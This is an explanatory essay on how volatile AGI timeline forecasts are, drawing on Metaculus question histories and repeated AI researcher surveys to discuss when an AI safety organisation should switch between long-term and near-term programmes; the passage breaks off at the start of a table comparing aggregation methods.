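# How much AGI timeline forecasts swing, and what that means for when AI safety organisations should change strategy

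## What a timeline forecast is and why an organisation might act on one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually called AI timelines. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes how the average forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts looks especially reliable.

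AI safety organisations, which try to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, can hardly avoid planning around these dates anyway. Training a researcher or building a new field takes years, and most of that work is worth much less if AGI comes first. So when a forecast changes sharply, board members ask whether to change strategy.

### Reading a forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. For example, a forecaster at the start of 2027 might divide a total probability of 100% among the coming years. The figures here are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

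| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 4% | 50% |
| 2033 to 2042 | 25% (2.5% a year) | 75% |
| After 2042, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, is the end of 2032. The quartiles, where the cumulative probability reaches 25% and 75%, are the spring of 2029 and the end of 2042. The same person could therefore honestly answer "2028" or "2032" without changing their beliefs. The two dates differ because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated near the present and thins out over decades. An average date does not help, because it is undefined if there is any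 chance that AGI never comes, as the online note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AGI soon. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI that can equal or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord complains that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

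Newspapers have made a related mistake. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the press had compared its old mode, 2027, with newer medians. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so about a year of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic.

A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same milestone by the same source. People normally quote a revision as the number of years the median moved, which can make a small change of mind look large. If five percentage points in the table move from 2029–2031 to after 2042, the mode stays at 2028 and the chance of AGI within five years falls only from 46% to 41%. But the median moves two years later, to the end of 2034, because there is so little probability in the years around it.

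The median also moves as time passes without AGI. If 2027 ends without AGI and our forecaster has learned nothing else, she removes the 8% probability she had given to AGI arriving by then and scales up the rest, which moves her median into 2034. But the number of years remaining, which is what matters for planning a programme, has changed little, from six to a little over six and a half.

### Whose forecast, and of what

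Most headline figures are aggregate forecasts, which combine many people's forecasts into one. The simplest method is to take the middle date. If three people say 2029, 2033 and 2060, the aggregate is 2033. If someone who says 2030 then replaces the third person, the aggregate drops three years even though nobody has changed their mind.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the usual steps for analysing a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the analysts fit a curve to the three points, then average the curves' probabilities year by year. Averaging the dates instead would not work, because nothing stops a respondent from writing an enormous number. Asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of the full automation of labour, respondents gave a median answer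 of 70 years and a mean answer of roughly 784,000. The choice of method matters even when the answers are less extreme. Epoch AI, a research group that pooled a set of published forecasting models, warned that the result depended even more on how one averaged the models than on how much one trusted each of them.

A forecast also depends on the milestone it is for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, whose forecast dates can be decades apart. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Although the two sound nearly the same, the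 medians in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Metaculus runs two AGI questions, one explicitly harder than the other. In late October 2025 the community's median for the easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was October 2027, and for the harder one it was June 2033. *In what year will we have AGI?*, another forecasting question, summarises the harder one as requiring a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from the human instructions, and score highly on a general-knowledge exam and a set of programming problems. The harder question's quartiles at the time were October 2028 and June 2045. The upper quartile was more than twice as far from the median as the lower, which again shows a long tail of later dates.

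Some forecasts depend on a condition that headlines omit. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports expert forecasts of when a commercial system will beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between those years.

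It also matters whether the forecaster means the first working system in a laboratory, its wide use, or its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

### An organisation with two programmes

A safety organisation might have money and staff for only one programme at a time. Its long programme puts graduates through doctorates and helps them start research groups, which is useful only if AGI is more than about five years away. Its short programme tests the models that companies are about to release and helps to repair their safeguards. That work is useful within a year or two, but most of it becomes outdated if AGI is far off. For simplicity, this example treats the two programmes as equally valuable, each in the future that suits it. If the organisation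 could switch without losing time or money, it would run the long programme whenever it thought the chance of AGI within five years was below 50%, that is, when its median forecast was more than five years away. In the table's forecast the chance is 46%, so the long programme is slightly better.

Some people would put the break-even point elsewhere because they disagree about what each programme is worth, which no forecast will settle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Ord, thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines, even though he put only about a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years. He argues that short timelines are riskier and easier to target, and that work done for them carries over to longer ones better than the reverse. Someone who agrees with him would start the short programme while the median was still well beyond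 five years. Ord leans towards longer-term work. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he reasons that a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its value. He adds that the things that take longest, such as founding a field, can grow to many times their original size. He accepts that safety work may be more neglected now than later, which favours acting early.

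Ord recommends that the community as a whole respond to uncertainty with a portfolio, backing some work suited to early arrival and some suited to late arrival. A large funder can spread its support this way, but our organisation can't do this well, if at all, because half a doctoral programme and half a testing team may achieve much less than a whole one of either.

If the organisation drops the long programme, it abandons students halfway through and lets go of staff whose skills do not transfer, then spends months hiring testers and earning the companies' trust. Its switching cost is the total of the money, time and lost work involved, and it incurs such a cost again if it changes back.

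A sensible organisation will therefore not switch as soon as the median crosses five years. At four years and eleven months the short programme is better, but not by enough to justify the upheaval. To use made-up numbers, the organisation might keep the long programme until the median falls below three years and, once it has switched, keep the short one until the median rises above eight. The range between three and eight years is its inaction band, within which it keeps its present strategy, whichever that is, because the benefit of changing would not justify the switching cost. How wide the band should be depends on that cost and on how the forecast tends to move.

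Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They also advise choosing in advance some observable events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. This is good advice for a government, which can prepare several responses at once. An organisation that runs only one programme still has to choose that programme, and if it picks such events in advance, it is already setting a rule for how much evidence should change its plans.

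### When the forecast moves

An organisation might follow either of two forecasts, each updated every six months. Successive medians in the first put AGI six, four, six, four and six years away. In the second, they put it ten, eight, six, four and two years away. A forecast's volatility is the typical size of its revisions per unit of time, regardless of direction, so both forecasts have the same volatility of two years per half-year. An organisation that changed programme whenever the median crossed five years would change four times on the first forecast and end where it started. On the second, it would change once, and that change would be worthwhile. The three-to-eight band would avoid all four changes on the first forecast. On the second, it would delay the change by half a year, until the forecast put AGI only two years away.

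Whether an organisation should act on a revised forecast depends on why the forecast moved. Part of any revision may be information, meaning the change a well-informed forecaster would also have made on the evidence available at the time. The rest is noise, which comes from mood, a different set of forecasters, new wording, a change of method or plain error, and tends to reverse later. The organisation should follow swings that are information, provided the benefit outweighs the disruption of changing strategy, and discount those that are noise. It cannot tell which kind it is seeing from the volatility figure alone.

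FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) gathers the successive medians of about fifteen forecasters. Most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, several then moved later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The shift towards later dates in 2025 could equally have been noise, since it reversed, or the first of two correct responses, to slower progress and then to faster. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. By 10 November, in the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance of this happening before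 2029. Their main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Our organisation would have had to decide whether this was reason enough to abandon its students that week.

Platform records are the natural place to start, because a Metaculus question stays open for years under one set of criteria and anyone can see how far and how often its forecast moved. But the forecasters change over that time. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the harder of the two questions, had 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 2030. By that October, it had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of June 2033. We can't tell from the median alone how much of the three-year shift came from the newcomers.

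Repeated surveys reach many more working researchers, but the gaps between rounds are long and the answers depend heavily on phrasing. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski reanalyses, the survey asked some researchers when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and their median answer was 20 years away. It asked others for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. This gap suggests that wording alone could shift forecasts considerably.

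When a named forecaster changes their forecast, at least the same person made both forecasts, and many of these forecasters publish their reasons. Readers can then ask whether the stated reason for the change was new information or an argument that had been available all along.

FutureSearch cites the principle behind statistical tests of the revisions themselves, which is that good Bayesians, people who update correctly on evidence, should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. If revisions tend to reverse, that suggests noise. If one revision predicts another in the same direction, that suggests the forecaster underreacted the first time, and the organisation should then move further than the forecast has. Strictly, the principle applies only to the probability of AGI by a fixed date. A median can move later just because a year has passed, as in the table. Short records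 also prove little, because four revisions in a row would go in the same direction one time in eight even if each direction were random.

The remaining check is to compare forecasts with what happened. AGI forecasts cannot yet be checked this way, and Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. Forecasters can be scored only on nearer-term questions, such as how well AI systems will do on a given test by a given date. Those scores can show whether people who moved their forecasts earlier also predicted the next year or two more accurately. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to AGI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, still disagreed with subject experts about the risks of AI after months of structured argument.

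## The record on forecasting platforms since 2020

Metaculus opened its question about "weakly general AI" in January 2020 and its harder AGI question that August. Forecasters usually call them the weak question and the strong question. Both are still open, and together they contain nearly seven years of forecasts from anyone who chose to take part.

### What would count

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of the weak question. A single software system must pass a Turing test of the kind required to win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots. It must score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.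 It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. It must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out four specialised programs bundled together.

The early wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web would probably exceed that limit. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. A system that could do all four things would therefore not resolve the question if nobody tested it on the Atari game, so a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run that test. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

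In a Metaculus listing from the second half of 2026, the question about weakly general AI was still open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027.

Besides the model car and the knowledge and programming tests, the strong question includes a much harder Turing test. It lasts two hours, the participants can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to expose the machine.

### The medians

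Second-hand figures for these questions are unreliable. In the review by 80,000 Hours, a graph caption gives the "mean" estimate where the text gives the median. The review also puts the 2020 median for the strong AGI question at fifty years away, or about 2070. If so, the median must have moved to a considerably earlier date by the start of 2022, even though forecasts drifted later throughout 2021.

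Dated copies of the Metaculus pages are safer, but most are recent, so the best evidence for the earlier years is what people wrote at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news report from spring 2023, gives both medians for that spring and for a year earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which analyses a forecasting tournament, gives both for the end of October 2022. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) gives the strong median for the start and end of 2025. Some of the months below are approximate.

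| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Anthony |
| January 2025 | – | July 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
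| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Anthony, Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The table does not show a large swing that occurred between its first two rows. The weak median rose by about fifteen years, from near 2032 in the second half of 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. The passing of time usually accounts for only a year or two of such drift.

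Both medians then fell steeply. People often attribute the fall to ChatGPT, but most of it happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By the end of October, the strong median had already moved 17 years earlier, out of a total shift of roughly 26 years by spring 2023. The weak median had moved about 14 years out of 17.

For almost two years after that, the strong median hardly moved. It fell by more than a year in early 2025, during the excitement over OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It then rose for the rest of the year. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been the previous year. The median had risen by three years and seven months from its low point in February 2025.

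80,000 Hours offers an explanation. People had hoped that models trained on maths and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also become good at messier jobs such as booking a flight, but this mostly didn't happen. Analysts also concluded that more than two-thirds of the new models' improvement came from letting them run for longer on each question, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase. Both are evidence for slower progress. But the presenter, Rob Wiblin, said he was not very confident in the explanation, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and each time found something else to scale up.

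According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the mood had already reversed by the time he published. In December 2025, programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects on its own.

The Metaculus medians were slow to follow. In June 2026, six months after that change of mood, the strong median was only nine months earlier than in January, and the weak median was eight months *later* than in October. The strong median then moved two years and three months earlier within about five months. When Wiblin recorded the episode on 3 July, he could already point to models finishing coding tasks that take a professional a full day, and to Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of its code. We can't tell from the medians alone whether many forecasters reacted late to evidence they could have used in spring, or whether something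 after June persuaded them.

Wiblin's preferred measure of progress, an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 tests, gives some reason to suspect that the swings in the forecasts were noise. On his reading, the index began to rise two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace into mid-2026. If that is right, the strong median moved three and a half years in one direction and then three years back while the rate of improvement stayed much the same. Forecasters could still have had good reasons to change their estimates, because a steady rise in the index does not show whether the methods behind it will soon stop producing gains.

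In these swings, the late end of the distribution moved much further than the early end. Between February and October 2025, the strong question's lower quartile moved two years later, the median a little over three years and the upper quartile seven. When the forecast moved earlier again in the second half of 2026, the lower quartile moved one year, from March 2029 to March 2028, while the upper quartile moved almost five, from June 2041 to October 2036. An organisation that mainly wants to know whether there is a serious chance of AGI soon would have seen less volatility by tracking the lower quartile instead of the median.

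### Measuring the speed of the fall

In spring 2023 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, estimated how fast the strong forecast was falling. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the predicted year of AGI against the date of the prediction and fitted a straight line to the points. Along this line, the predicted year fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. The post then extended the line to 9 October 2025, when forecasters would have been predicting that AGI would arrive that same day.

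On the extrapolated line, the predicted date moves 5.5 years earlier each calendar year while the present moves forward by one, so the gap between them closes by 6.5 years annually. For the gap to reach zero in October 2025, it must have been about 16 years in April 2023. But forecasters at that time were saying about ten years, the figure in the post's title. The line overestimated the gap by about six years when the extrapolation began, because it also had to pass through the high forecasts of 2021.

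A commenter pointed out that the chart looked like an upside-down V, with the forecast date moving later throughout 2021 and then dropping sharply. A new line fitted only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 forecast years per calendar year, so the gap between the forecast date and the present shrank by 17 years per year. On the new line, the gap was about nine years in April 2023, much closer to what forecasters were saying at the time, and reached zero on 31 October 2023. The refit moved the implied arrival of AGI two years earlier without any new data.

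Both extrapolations were wrong. In October 2025, the strong median was June 2033, nearly eight years away. In the roughly 21 months after the post, the median moved earlier by about three months, while the two extrapolations implied shifts of roughly 10 and 28 years.

The commenters disagreed about the shape of the trend. One put the turning point in December 2021 and was puzzled, because the research results that might have caused it, such as Google's PaLM language model, came out the following year. Another replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021. A third reading was that forecasters had made one very steep revision in early 2022 and that the median had been fairly flat since. This reading fits the past badly, because the strong median fell by more than eight years between October 2022 and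 spring 2023, but it was much the best guide to what happened next.

So one chart supported a current speed of 5.5 years per year, 16, or almost nothing, depending on where the person fitting it chose to start. The choice is especially treacherous when people make it after looking at the chart, because the natural place to start is the last peak, and a line from a peak will always be steep. The later medians show the same thing:

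| Window for the strong median | Average movement per calendar year |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to the latest reading | about 6 years earlier |
| Spring 2023 to the latest reading | about 3 months earlier |
| February 2025 to January 2026 | nearly 4 years later |

Even a well-chosen window would not justify extending the line, because good forecasters should not be able to predict their own next revision.

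### How much the forecasts have swung

We can add up the movements between successive medians, which doesn't require fitting a line. Where a source gives only a year, we use the middle of that year.

| | Weak (from early 2020) | Strong (from spring 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 23 years earlier | 27 years earlier |
| Total movement in either direction | 28 years | 34 years |
| Largest change in about a year | 17 years earlier | 26 years earlier |
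| Reversals of direction | 2 | 2 |
| Net change since spring 2023 | 1.6 years later | 0.9 years earlier |
| Total movement since spring 2023 | 3.3 years | 8.2 years |

Over the full period, most of the movement was in one direction, and an organisation that ignored it would have been badly out of step with the forecasters. Since spring 2023, however, the strong median has moved more than eight years in total, for a net change of eleven months. Its volatility over that time was about 2.4 years per calendar year, and the weak median's was about one.

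These are minimum figures, since a reading taken between two others can add to the total but never reduce it. Including the weak question's early low of 2032 and its high of 2047 doubles its total movement to 58 years and raises its reversals from two to four, while the net change stays the same. The number of reversals is particularly sensitive to small movements. In July 2025 the weak median was 2 May 2027, thirteen days later than in August, and a strict count would treat that as two more reversals.

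On the strong question, the median number of years remaining fell from about eight and a half in spring 2023 to just over five in February 2025, rose to nearly eight by January 2026, and then fell to about four. If our organisation had followed this median and switched at five years, it would have come within weeks or months of dropping its students in early 2025, shortly before the forecast lengthened again. If it had followed the weak question's median, it would have dropped them by spring 2023.

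### Why a platform's median moves

Some of this movement comes from how a public forecasting site works, most obviously because the people forecasting change. About 20 people had answered the weak question by early 2020, and The Decoder reported 747 by spring 2023. In spring 2022 the number rose from 284 to 354 within a month, as the median fell from 2042 to 2036. People at the time wondered whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or worried newcomers had arrived with shorter timelines.

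An extreme case shows how far newcomers could move the median. If the 70 new people, a fifth of the enlarged group, were all certain that AGI would come sooner than nearly everyone else expected, the new median would be the date to which the old group gave a chance of about 38%. We lack the old group's full distribution, but Epoch AI recorded the distribution for the strong question in October 2022, which gave a 29% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2039. On those figures, the 38% point falls around 2034, five years before the median. Newcomers alone could therefore have produced most of a six-year drop, but only if they held remarkably uniform views.

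The same explanation works less well for late 2026. The strong question on Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters in June, and about the same number after the median had fallen by more than two years. Most of that fall must have come from existing forecasters changing their predictions.

Metaculus schedules both questions to close around 2200, so a forecaster who loses interest has little reason to update an old answer. Old answers slow the median's response to new evidence, which may be part of why it barely moved in the first half of 2026. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight to limit the problem, but this means that a fairly small number of active users can shift the median while the rest do nothing. The distribution also shows signs of neglect, or at least of imprecision. In December 2024, the forecast on Anthony's question still included a 0.4% chance that weakly general AI had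 arrived before the end of March 2020.

The participants also don't represent any wider group. 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. Some are also not wholly serious. In October 2025 the page for Anthony's question listed factors that might change the date, and users voted on how strong each one was. A war over Taiwan had the most votes, with 27, and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna came second, with 22. The appearance of AI agents that could reliably carry out more than fifty steps in a row had only one vote, although it is the sort of evidence that ought to move a forecast.

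The criteria are also a problem. 80,000 Hours objects that the strong question demands too much in one respect, because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too little in another, because it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific ideas. A system could meet the criteria and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. AI might also take over AI research while the question stayed open because no robot could assemble a model car. That second case would matter enormously to a safety organisation, but the median forecast might not reflect it.

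The median date for the weak question keeps receding. It was two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and again in June 2026, even though AI improved a great deal over those eighteen months. Most likely, forecasters were waiting for somebody to run an odd set of tests on a single system, and the date moved back a month for every month that nobody did.

Finally, forecasts on related questions are inconsistent, as commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed in 2023. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A superintelligence should be able to pass the strong question's tests, so strong AGI should arrive no later than superintelligence. Yet in October 2025 the medians on Anthony's page put strong AGI 68 months after weak AGI and superintelligence only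 33 months after it. One commenter had attributed such gaps to differences in the criteria, and another replied that the order must still hold.

The second commenter was right about the ordering, though medians of skewed distributions don't have to add up, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for the strong AGI question. Even so, it is hard to attribute a gap of almost three years to the way medians add. By the latest Metaculus reading, the gap had shrunk to ten months, almost entirely because the strong AGI median had moved earlier. Adding the forecast time between weak AGI and superintelligence to the weak AGI median gives a rough superintelligence date of July 2030 as of October 2025, and January 2030 as of the latest reading. That implied date moved by six months, while the strong AGI median moved by more than two and a half years.

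Other platforms add little evidence so far. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a market that copies the criteria of the strong Metaculus question. In spring 2026 it showed an expected date of 2036, about three years after the Metaculus median. The expected date is a mean, so it could differ from the Metaculus median even if the two groups of forecasters agreed. Measuring how far Manifold's forecast swings would also take more than this one reading.

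## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. They write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. Metaculus medians, by contrast, depend on who happens to be interested, because anyone can forecast there.

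### Who answers

The early rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round received 738 responses. For 2023, Grace's team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, they wrote to around 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%.

That could easily bias the results. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Sarma and colleagues worry instead that a survey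 of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. A survey of similar size in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. Most of this argument is about the extinction questions. For timelines, the most relevant known bias is in where respondents studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but researchers with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. A more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

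### How the answers become one curve

Grace's team splits the respondents at random. Half get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team asks both groups to consider when HLMI becomes feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

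Someone in the fixed-probabilities half might answer 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers in 2023. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail and two adjustable parameters, to those three points. They do this for every respondent and average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Two parameters are too few to fit three points exactly, and some of the fits are poor. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he used a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed.

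*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The team first published the 2022 figure as 2059, but small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it by a year. The HLMI median therefore moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". The median for full automation of labour (FAOL) also fell, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

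The fourth round took place in December 2024, and the results appeared around September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, in 2050. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

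A four-year shift on one question is weak evidence that researchers had become more cautious. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 task questions, so each question got about 250 answers. A similarly designed survey of 1,000 people would get about 100 answers per question. Todd's median may also have been calculated differently from the 2023 figure, which came from averaged curves.

### How much of the fall came from the sample

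Between 2022 and 2023 the number of respondents nearly quadrupled and the number of venues tripled. A larger sample reduces the role of chance in who answers, but it doesn't in itself make the median earlier or later, and the role of chance was already fairly small. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. If the same share of respondents saw it in 2022, about 450 answered it that year. Even if opinion were as divided as possible, chance would typically shift the difference between the two average probabilities by less than three percentage points.

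The actual difference was several times larger. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, while the 2023 forecast gave 50% by that year.

The four new venues are a more serious concern, because researchers who publish there might always have expected HLMI sooner. Suppose they made up half of the 2023 respondents, and the other half thought the same as respondents had in 2022. For the average to reach 50%, the newcomers would have had to give HLMI a 67% chance by 2047, twice the figure for their colleagues at NeurIPS and ICML. The true 2022 curve probably lies above the straight line, which would narrow this gap, but the gap would still be remarkable between people who do similar work and often publish in one another's venues.

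Grace and colleagues checked whether including more venues changed the opinions reported, and concluded that it had no notable effect. AI Impacts reports that answers about existential risk also stayed similar when the survey pool grew.

The new venues might also have brought in more researchers educated in Asia, whose forecasts differed from everyone else's by 11 years. But even if the share of respondents educated in Asia had risen from zero to 100%, this would explain only about 11 of the 13 years, and the real change must have been far smaller.

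A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk came out between the two rounds, and people with strong views may have become keener to take part. But a bias that was the same in both rounds would mostly cancel out, so this could explain the shift only if the pattern of refusals changed a great deal within fourteen months. Perhaps a few of the thirteen years came from the sample, and the rest was very likely a real change in what researchers thought.

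The change in the FAOL median is also statistically significant. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers from respondents who were given fixed probabilities, using a test that sets aside the most extreme answers. If views had not changed, a difference that large would appear in about one in 200 surveys.

Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

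### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because HLMI is about tasks and the occupations covered by FAOL are each a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or soon after it.

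Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the FAOL dates are later, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The FAOL respondents also first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may well have led them to give later dates than they would have given for "tasks" in general. Some people may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have given the date when employers would actually replace their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

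### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The other framing effect involves no difference in meaning at all. A respondent with a settled view of HLMI could answer either version, and both sets of answers would lie on the same curve. These are the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
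| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Respondents given fixed years put both the 10% point and the 50% point twice as far away as the other half did. The effect remains after fitting and averaging the curves, with the fixed-years half reaching 50% after 34 years and the other half after 17. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change from 2022 to 2023, even though respondents were assigned a version at random.

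Adamczewski finds the same pattern for single occupations. A forecast of a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 would have been the median among respondents given fixed years, but later than about 85% of forecasts from those given fixed probabilities.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The HLMI median of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups whose separate answers would have been about 2040 and 2057.

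### 2047, 2073 or 2110

Adamczewski also changed how the analysts combine the answers. When probabilities are averaged, a tenfold change in one person's forecast can have almost no effect. In his example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, for an average of 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Averaging odds would respond much more strongly, but that method breaks down on this survey. In nearly every year, some respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the combined result to the same extreme.

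He settled on the median, the middle respondent's probability for each year. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he thinks they are about much the same thing and because the press had mostly reported the earlier HLMI date.

| Question | Method of combining | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
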